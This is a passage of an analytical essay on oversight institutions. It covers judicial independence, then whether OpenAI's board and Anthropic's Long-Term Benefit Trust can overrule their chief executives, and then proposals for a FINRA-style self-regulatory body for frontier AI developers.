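A rival explanation is that the rules matter less than the political competition behind them. A party that may soon be in opposition has a reason to want judges whom the next government can't control, but a party that expects to govern for decades gains little from judges who can obstruct it. If power changes hands regularly, each side may leave the courts alone as long as the other does. J. Mark Ramseyer used this reasoning in 1994 to explain why politicians in Japan, where one party had governed almost without interruption since 1955, had more influence over judges' careers than politicians in the United States did. If this explanation is right, legal protection and actual independence go together because competition produces both, and copying the law into a country with one dominant party would achieve little.

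Some of the cross-country results fit the idea that governments respect courts because they may later want protection themselves. The gap between law and practice is smaller where there are more veto players and more democracy, and governments comply more with rulings where elections are fair. But fair elections aren't always close, and they could also increase compliance by letting voters punish a government that defies the courts, whether or not that government wants protection for itself.

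The 2003 study found that countries with more riots had more independent courts, which Hayo and Voigt interpreted as a sign that insecure governments are more willing to insulate judges. But riots are a poor measure of electoral competition, and the sample had no highly unstable countries. Riots also had almost no correlation with legal independence (0.003), although a party seeking insurance against losing power would presumably try to write judicial independence into law.

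Other evidence contradicts the theory in newer democracies. Maria Popova compared Russia with Ukraine, where elections were more competitive, and found that competition increased political pressure on Ukrainian courts. In a 2013 comparison of many democracies, Aylin Aydın found that competition was associated with more independent courts in established democracies but less independent ones in developing democracies. A government that might lose the next election has a long-term reason to protect judges, but also an urgent reason to want favourable rulings before the vote. The urgent reason may outweigh the long-term one if losing office could mean prosecution, or if the government doesn't trust its rivals to leave the courts alone in return.

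The theory also predicts only that parties will want protection, not that they will choose a neutral council to provide it. Hungary's Fidesz, for example, gave its own appointees nine-year terms. A party has reason to accept mixed appointment mainly when its rivals have enough votes to block anything else.

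## Have the boards and trusts of AI companies been able to overrule their chief executives?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, limited their own control before any rival could force them to. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss him. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let a body meant to serve the company's mission choose all or most of the directors. Of the two boards, only OpenAI's has dismissed a chief executive, and he returned within five days.

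### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the same directors controlled. They had no duty to increase investors' profits, and neither investors nor staff could vote them out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this arrangement, according to TIME's 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

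On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many held valuable equity, and the dismissal put the company's valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Microsoft and venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return.

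The board gave way. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors acceptable to both sides. The departing directors did get Altman to return without his board seat and agree to an independent review of the affair. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

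Formally, OpenAI's directors were about as independent as a board can be, since they chose their own successors and nobody else could remove them. But most of the company's value lay in staff who could all leave for the same new employer within days, an option that a minister's civil servants don't have. For its dismissal of the chief executive to last, the board needed enough of the staff to keep working, and it had told them very little about its reasons.

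#### Did the board make things worse?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that directors like these can defeat their own purpose. Their paper, which Gioino describes, compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a self-appointing board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

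Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He says the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, yet Altman is still there, while they and several leading safety researchers have left. This account of their motives doesn't match the review's finding, but the two overlap, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either. In 2026, former directors testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them.

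Fried also makes a stronger case for what happened than for what caused it. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under a different chief executive. The comparison also rests on very few companies. Gioino counts only three that have ever given such guardians power over investors, the third being Anthropic. But both boards that used this power against the people running or owning the business lost.

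### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company. Although a stake of that size would not normally be enough to control a board, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms this power.

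According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's internal framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of a group of employees. So the committee can reverse a specific decision by the chief executive without having to dismiss him.

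This power may be easier to use than the one the board used in 2023. Delaying one model would hurt employees much less than losing a popular leader and perhaps the value of their shares, so they would have less reason to revolt. But a long or repeated halt could threaten OpenAI's value in the same way, and the agreement doesn't stop staff from leaving.

The foundation's control over the company's board is of limited use because, according to Gioino, nearly every foundation director also sat on that board in June 2026. If those directors failed to restrain Altman, they would have to vote, as the foundation's board, to remove themselves from the company's. Gioino also writes that Altman selected the current board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors who sit on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

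OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the overlap between its foundation's board and its company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He can hear what management tells the directors, which partly reduces his dependence on others for information. Kolter and Christiano cannot outvote the directors who sit on both boards, but Kolter leads the committee that can halt a release.

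The attorney general's role is the clearest improvement on 2023. No outside party was committed to defending the old board's powers, whereas OpenAI now needs his agreement to change the terms. Fried doubts that this will last. He told Gioino that the directors are not really more constrained than they were in 2023, and that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. The attorney general could refuse, but he is an elected politician in the state where OpenAI has its headquarters.

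### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust into the company's investment documents in 2021. Anthropic announced the finished version in 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share, called Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The share pays nothing, and the trustees can't sell it. The number of directors they elect was to grow to a majority of the board within four years.

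Anthropic's case for its trust starts from *externalities*, costs or benefits that fall on people who have no part in a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company, but the general public can't charge it for risks to national security or for economic disruption. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that status alone doesn't make its directors answer to anyone except shareholders, so the trust is meant to act as "a different kind of stockholder" that can replace directors who neglect the mission.

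Anthropic wanted the trustees to prepare for extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. The trust works mainly through its choice of directors, while Meta's Oversight Board reviews individual decisions about posts.

#### Who chooses the trustees?

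After a year-long search, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the trust that oversees the company. The trustees have since elected new ones themselves, a method known as co-optation. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

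Anthropic also has a continuing role in choosing trustees. In July 2026 it wrote that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". This may only mean asking managers for names, but it gives managers a chance to discourage a choice they dislike. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they regularly need their fellow trustees' support to stay.

The trust has rarely had all its seats filled. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Christiano, who is now at OpenAI's foundation, left in April 2024. Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that two more of the original trustees left in January 2026 and that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. That left three trustees until Ben Bernanke,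 a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth in July.

Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Stubbs filled one of the two vacancies in October. By this count, the trust has had fewer than five members since December 2023. If trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could control the trust whenever it had three members.

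Cuéllar's move is a clear example of the problem that overseers may hope for a later job with the people they oversee. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company to get the job. But the other trustees have now seen that a colleague can go straight from overseeing Anthropic's managers to joining them, which could tempt them to go easy on the company. Banning such moves for a few years after a trustee leaves would remove that temptation.

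### Who fills the seven seats?

Before Anthropic listed its shares, its board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held them on 7 October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Holders of preferred shares, which investors had bought in funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, held two of them. By elimination, the former White House official Chris Liddell held the third, and the fourth was vacant.

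The trust had briefly held a majority that spring. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that the company had publicly credited the trust with only three appointments, so the identity of the fourth was unclear. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, first inferred that it was Liddell, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, which would mean the trust's majority depended on one of the company's own executives.

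The majority lasted less than six weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive and one of the trust's directors, stepped down on 22 May, leaving three directors on each side. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could have won any ordinary vote that split the board evenly between the trust's directors and the others.

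Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 under new rules. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, these let the trust elect a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders control the election of the other three. According to an Associated Press report, condensed in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust instead elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. In this account, the trust nominates the seventh, but a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control must consent before that director can take or lose the seat.

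Both accounts could be accurate if the trust formally elects four directors but needs the committee's consent for one of them, the seventh director. This would explain why general summaries describe the trust as electing a majority, while the more detailed report adds a condition.

The trust's power may have made it easier for a founder to sit on Anthropic's nominating committee. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

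### Who would win a contested vote?

If the trustees want to stop something the chief executive is determined to do, and directors vote with whoever elected them, the result depends on the seventh seat.

| Rule for the seventh seat | Trust's directors | Founders' directors | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fills it freely | 4 | 3 | The trust |
| Trust could fill it freely, but it is vacant | 3 | 3 | The chief executive, if he can still break ties |
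| Founders' committee must consent, and it is filled | 3 | 3 | Whichever side the seventh director joins |
| Founders' committee must consent, and it is vacant | 3 | 3 | The chief executive, if he can still break ties |

The listing may have changed the tie-breaking rule. If the rule survived, the founders' committee has little reason to agree to a seventh director who might oppose them, because an empty seat already gives them the deciding vote. They could wait, as Spain's Popular Party did. If the rule is gone, a tied vote normally defeats a proposal, which still helps the chief executive if he can act without the board's approval.

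The chief executive probably couldn't break a tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. If he also had to abstain, the trust's three directors could outvote the other two, but if he could vote, a three-to-three split would leave him in his job.

The trustees can't dismiss a chief executive themselves. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they can choose and remove directors, who would then have to dismiss him. Directors have their own legal duties and may disagree with the trustees. The trust could keep replacing directors until it found some who agreed, but only in the seats it controls alone. That would take time, and OpenAI's experience suggests that staff could organise against a dismissal within days.

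The trust would have to act just as indirectly to halt a dangerous model. It is entitled to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which could give it time to act through its directors. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to leave release decisions to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power to halt a model, but fewer safeguards against overlap with the company's board.

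#### The founders as a check on each other

Anthropic's founders hold their voting power jointly, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. Founder LLC holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to vote the share. Four of the seven founders could therefore replace the directors who support the chief executive when those seats came up for election. If the trust's directors sided with them, they would control the whole board.

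In practice, the other founders may be a stronger check on him than the trust is. They know the business, have the same information he has and would probably take many of the staff with them if they left. But they only check him if they disagree with him, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they had stayed united since leaving OpenAI. They also don't protect the public when all seven founders want to take the same risk.

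CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported in September that the arrangement would last only as long as three of the founders kept a minimum number of shares. If only three still did, two people could direct a majority of the shareholder vote. Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. The trust should then be much stronger, since no other shareholder will start with half the votes.

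### Who can overrule the trust?

Even if the trust won a vote on the board, others might be able to take its powers away. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend its rules. The trustees could agree on changes with shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the rules without the trustees' consent, a route the lawyers called a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to rise as the technology became more powerful.

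The claim that 85% of shareholders could override the trust circulated before the listing. It came from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which defines the rights of the company's shares. AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate from the state of Delaware for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. But Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any way to abolish the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

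Anthropic's prospectus appears to have moved this power towards the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the version filed that October, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The new share classes fit his reading, since employees other than the founders receive a separate Class E stock that pays nothing and votes only on limited matters, and changes to the trust could well be one of those matters.

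If an override still needed 85% of all shareholder votes, and the Class F share counted towards it, other investors could no longer remove the trust without the agreement of the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. To remove it themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everybody else's votes. A different voting rule might change these numbers, but outside investors have clearly lost influence since Fried and Reiter wrote.

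If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff are the people most likely to defeat its trust, just as OpenAI's leaders and staff defeated its board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's may be able to vote instead, which would be less damaging to the company and so easier to do. On that reading, the trust could overrule the chief executive only when he had lost the support of most of the founders or of the employees.

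### Is a limited trust better than a strong one?

Fried thinks Anthropic's trust is a better arrangement than OpenAI's old board because others can end it. He argues that guardians who know they can be removed will push the company in the direction they want but stop before investors revolt. He also points out that the trustees can nominate only a majority of the board, and that some board decisions need a supermajority. On this view, a trust with modest powers may survive long enough to use them, while a board with absolute power, like OpenAI's old one, risks a confrontation that it will lose.

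Fried was writing about a limit imposed by investors, who mainly want to protect their money, and his argument applies poorly to a limit imposed by the founders. The trust exists partly in case the company's leaders make a dangerous decision, and it can't guard against that well if it has to stop whenever they object. Under a threat from the founders, the trust could still side with them against commercial pressure, but it could not side with investors against a reckless founder, as it could if the threat came from investors.

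The company can answer that its founders are the most committed to the mission. It describes them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Protecting them from shareholders may well be the best defence against pressure to compromise on safety. But these are reasons to trust the founders, and an oversight body is meant to help when that trust turns out to be misplaced.

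AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a related objection in 2024, well before the listing. It argued that Anthropic had kept the important details secret and so had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. TIME reports that during the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients had asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them that it could not. His answer would reassure investors but worry critics, because it suggested that the trust's power was limited.

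The other complaint is about who the trustees are. Matheny and Christiano were the two original members with the strongest backgrounds in AI safety. After they left and before Stubbs joined, Kingston observed that the remaining trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but not the risk of losing control of AI systems. Mowshowitz similarly sees the trust as serving good corporate governance, not AI safety. Stubbs has scientific expertise, but in astrophysics.

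### What the trust has done so far

The trust's visible influence is its choice of directors. Two of the people it appears to have chosen, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, is the lead independent director. Anthropic also says the trustees advise its leaders on major decisions. No one has reported the trust removing a director, blocking a model or making the chief executive change his mind.

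This silence is hard to interpret. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the trustees to object, just as British ministers concede amendments to avoid losing votes in the House of Lords. The trustees may also have agreed with every important decision the company made. Anthropic would have little reason to publicise either, especially before selling shares.

The long vacancy on the board is more telling, because the trust could have filled that seat on its own under the rules that applied before the listing. A new director would have restored its majority while the company was redrawing its share structure and giving the founders half of the shareholder vote. The trustees may have struggled to find a suitable candidate, especially as the trust was short of members itself. But for those months the chief executive held the tie-breaking vote because the trust had not used the main power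 it was created to have.

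## Who would choose the members of a council for the whole frontier AI industry?

The boards and trusts of OpenAI and Anthropic can restrain only their own companies, and a rival can still do whatever they forbid. In 2026 several proposals for a council covering the whole American industry took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. It regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, first suggested an AI version in April 2026. His article tries to supply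 the institutional details he thinks the other proposals leave out.

### FINRA's board

FINRA has 22 governors. Ten come from the industry, 11 represent the public, and the last seat belongs to FINRA's chief executive. (Thomas counts 12 public governors, probably by including the chief executive.) Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors in separate contests for small, mid-size and large firms, so the biggest companies can't take every seat. The board itself appoints the other three and all the public governors, 14 of the 22 in total, from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. Governors serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row.

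According to FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, public governors must outnumber industry governors. But if the ten industry governors vote together, they need only two more votes for a majority. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but may have worked in the industry before. One of the current 11 public governors is a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and another was chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler. Two more used to run the SEC division that oversees trading. Their careers don't show how they vote, and a board that supervises brokers needs people who understand the business, but the rule still protects the public less than its wording suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* mentions persistent concerns about "composition drift", in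 which public members' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities.

The arbitration service that FINRA runs for disputes between investors and brokers provides better evidence of industry influence. Each side can strike names from a randomly generated list of arbitrators. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), a study of roughly 9,000 securities cases by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those who tended to favour consumers. Brokerage firms go through arbitration repeatedly and learn which arbitrators are sympathetic, while most investors go through it once. So a procedure that gives both sides the same veto can still favour the side that knows more about the candidates.

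### Thomas's board for AI

Thomas would begin the membership with every company that maintains a model trained with at least $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, a measure of computing. Only a handful of models now pass that threshold. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Companies that offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would answer directly to the supervising agency and have no part in the self-regulatory body. The agency rather than the board would set the threshold, because the existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

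The member companies would elect the industry governors together. Thomas prefers this to one seat per company, because a company with its own seat could use it to push for rules that mostly burden its rivals. He accepts that the founding companies may each insist on a seat at first. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Terms would be staggered and longer than a president's four-year term, and only the board could remove a member.

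A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The industry governors and the sitting independent governors would then vote separately, and the candidate would need a majority in each group. The supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants people with judgement and political skill who are used to challenging managers. They would be more like activist investors than eminent academics, since the staff would supply the technical knowledge.

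#### How safe is a majority of two?

On a board of nine independent and seven industry governors, the industry's seven need two of the nine to win a vote if they vote together. By the formula used earlier for loyal appointers, if each independent governor has a 0.1 probability of siding with them on a rule, they win about 23% of the time. With a probability of 0.3, they win about 80% of the time. If the board instead had 11 independent and five industry governors, those figures would fall to about 2% and 43%. A small independent majority is an effective check only if the independent governors are very hard to persuade or the industry governors disagree among themselves.

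Thomas expects developers to disagree because any given rule will burden some more than others, so one of them will usually want it enforced against the rest. This is plausible for a test that one company passes and another fails, but less plausible for a rule that would slow all of them down. A council meant to guard against catastrophic risks would sometimes have to make such rules.

The electorate is also tiny. If five companies vote for seven seats by simple majority, three that agree can fill all seven. FINRA limits this problem among its thousands of brokerage firms by holding separate contests for firms of different sizes. That would make little sense for five developers, and proportional voting would suit them better.

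#### Who gains from an empty seat?

If both groups must approve a new independent governor, that person is a jointly approved member in the sense used earlier. This requirement should keep out industry loyalists and people the industry regards as hostile or ignorant. The arbitration evidence calls for some caution, but sitting governors would know far more about candidates than a first-time investor knows about arbitrators.

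Deadlock is a bigger danger. Any four of the seven industry governors could block every candidate, and Thomas's article gives no default for when the groups can't agree. Suppose governors serve six years and three of the nine independents leave every two years. If the industry governors blocked their replacements, they would have a 7–6 majority once the first three left. The supervising agency could produce the same result by vetoing every candidate. Neither the companies nor the president would have to capture any independent governors, and if they worked together, they would have two ways to keep the seats empty.

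Letting governors stay until a successor arrives would remove the industry's advantage, but the sitting independents could then keep their seats by refusing to agree on a successor, much as Spain's judicial council stayed in office after its term expired. A better default would be to hold the kind of draw described earlier, between one candidate from each group, if there is no agreement after a fixed number of weeks.

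Thomas writes that the agency could veto candidates but need not confirm them, though his list of its duties includes confirming the board. The difference matters because an agency whose consent was required could leave a seat empty by doing nothing, whereas one with only a veto would have to refuse a candidate openly.

#### The first governors

The approval rule can't be used to choose the first independent governors, because there are no independent governors yet to vote on them. Thomas suggests naming them in the statute that creates the body or forming a selection committee of industry, agency, civil-society and political representatives. The first choice would have lasting effects, as in any body that helps choose its own successors. The statute would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so a party that controlled Congress and the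 White House could choose the whole first group.

Leaving removal to the board protects governors from the president and from the companies that elected them, but a majority could use that power to remove difficult colleagues. Thomas doesn't say what grounds or how many votes a dismissal would need. Requiring stated misconduct and a majority of each group would make such abuse harder.

### Money and staff

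Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The board would set its own budget, subject to the agency's approval, within a minimum and a maximum that the statute would fix as a share of spending on computing. The levy would make the body less dependent on any one developer, and the minimum would stop a hostile agency from underfunding it. Some developers, such as Google, also sell computing power, so some of the money would still come directly from developers.

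Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also wants the industry to provide most of the money because testing is expensive and skilled people are scarce. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. The Council on Foreign Relations would instead let industry pay for shared testing equipment but keep any company's money from influencing the standards that define "safe". It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A compulsory levy is safer because a developer that dislikes a result can't take its money to another tester.

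The board would approve rules written by technical staff and committees, which would include people on loan from the developers. Independent governors would depend on those people for expertise, as lay members of judicial councils depend on judges. Thomas partly addresses this by proposing that each developer name safety officers, who would form a committee across all the companies with direct access to the board. The body could license these officers, who could keep the licence if they changed employers. An officer who reported a problem would still risk losing their job, but would have a professional standing that the employer couldn't take away.

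### Is a private board safer than an agency?

Thomas wants a private board mainly because the *Slaughter* ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will. He accepts that any supervising agency will now be under political control, so he thinks independence has to come from the board, whose members no president could fire. For the supervising agency, he considers the SEC, the trade and communications commissions and several departments, finds drawbacks in all of them, and settles on a new supervisor in the Commerce Department. It would be built around staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models.

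FINRA's governors are less protected from removal. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can remove a director of a self-regulatory organisation who wilfully breaks the law, abuses the position or fails without good reason to enforce the rules. So Thomas's board would be more independent than its model, FINRA, in this respect.

But secure seats protect the governors, not their decisions. If the staff find a model unsafe, the developer can appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. If the president wants the model released, the agency's head might reverse the board for fear of being fired, and only the court would be left. The agency could also refuse to approve a strict rule, or write its own rule if it judged the board's answer to a request inadequate. Thomas would let the agency edit rules only on listed subjects and would require public comment, stated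 reasons and judicial review. These limits would make interference slower and more visible, but a determined president could still often win.

The board's advantage over an agency is therefore narrower than Thomas claims. A president who has filled an agency with appointees can make sure it never issues an unwelcome finding. A private board could still issue one, and the president's appointee would have to overrule it publicly. Opposition commissioners' dissents used to serve a similar purpose.

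#### The limits on private rulemaking

The US Constitution also prevents a private board from becoming much more powerful. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the government may not give a private body authority without supervising it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that bound everyone else, objecting that private businesses would be regulating their own competitors. Four years later the Court accepted a revised law under which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

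That fits Thomas's plan for making rules, because no rule would take effect without the agency's approval. The approval can be a formality. In 2025 the Court upheld a telecoms fund run by a private company because the company's proposals needed an agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". A friendly agency could therefore let a private board do nearly all the work, but the law would still require the agency to have the power to stop the board, and a hostile president could use that power.

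Enforcement is less settled, because two federal appeals courts have disagreed about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that the FTC supervises. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's enforcement powers on 17 December 2025 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). It reasoned that the FTC could review penalties and could write rules requiring the Authority to get its permission before any enforcement. The Fifth Circuit ruled the other way on 11 June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026). The Authority could open investigations, impose fines and sue without the FTC's approval, and the court thought that review at the end came too late.

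Thomas leaves the heaviest penalties, such as suspending a model after release, to the agency. But his board's staff would investigate developers and impose lighter sanctions, and the agency would have no right to halt an investigation. Adding that right would probably satisfy the Fifth Circuit, but it would also let a president's appointee stop an investigation into a favoured company.

A different legal challenge could defeat the whole idea. The Constitution requires *officers of the United States*, people who hold continuing posts with significant federal authority, to be appointed in particular ways, normally by the president with the Senate's consent. The Cato Institute argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the horseracing authority's directors are officers, whatever the law calls them. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because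 the authority is private. The federal government, defending the authority's powers, had asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, and in early December 2026 the Court was considering whether to hear the case.

If the Court adopted Cato's view, neither developers nor sitting governors could fill seats on an AI board that made binding rules. The president or another permitted official would have to appoint its members, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* would then probably let the president dismiss them. The same constitutional rule already limits mixed appointment in federal agencies. In 1974 Congress let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Supreme Court struck that arrangement down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), so the president now nominates all six. Using a private body is one of the few ways left for several appointers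 to fill a federal council with real power, and the Court may rule that out too.

Existing agencies also face legal risks. Somin (2026) suggests in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* that agencies Congress meant to be independent might now be unlawful altogether. This supports Thomas's choice of the Commerce Department, which was never independent.

### From a White House draft to a private authority

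In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, according to Thomas, and Google's followed FINRA's structure. In an essay on 14 July, Hassabis called for a standards body with federal supervision. Under Google's proposal, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it.

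The White House plan then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site that draws on reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

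Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set up a body themselves, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026). The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself or how to divide that work with CAISI.

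Reports on the plan name possible leaders for the authority but give no rules for choosing its board. Those under consideration included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of them. Three companies that the authority would oversee are drawing up the list. They aren't simply choosing allies, since several candidates have worked for governments or for organisations that test AI companies' models. But even an independent-minded leader would know that the companies had chosen them and could replace them.

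Without government backing, the authority would also lack most of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that leaves FINRA generally can't do business with the public, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary body and keep operating. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety cooperation from competition law, because rivals that agree to delay their products may otherwise be breaking it. He suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary agreement and buy AI only from companies that comply. The authority as reported has no such support from Congress or the president.

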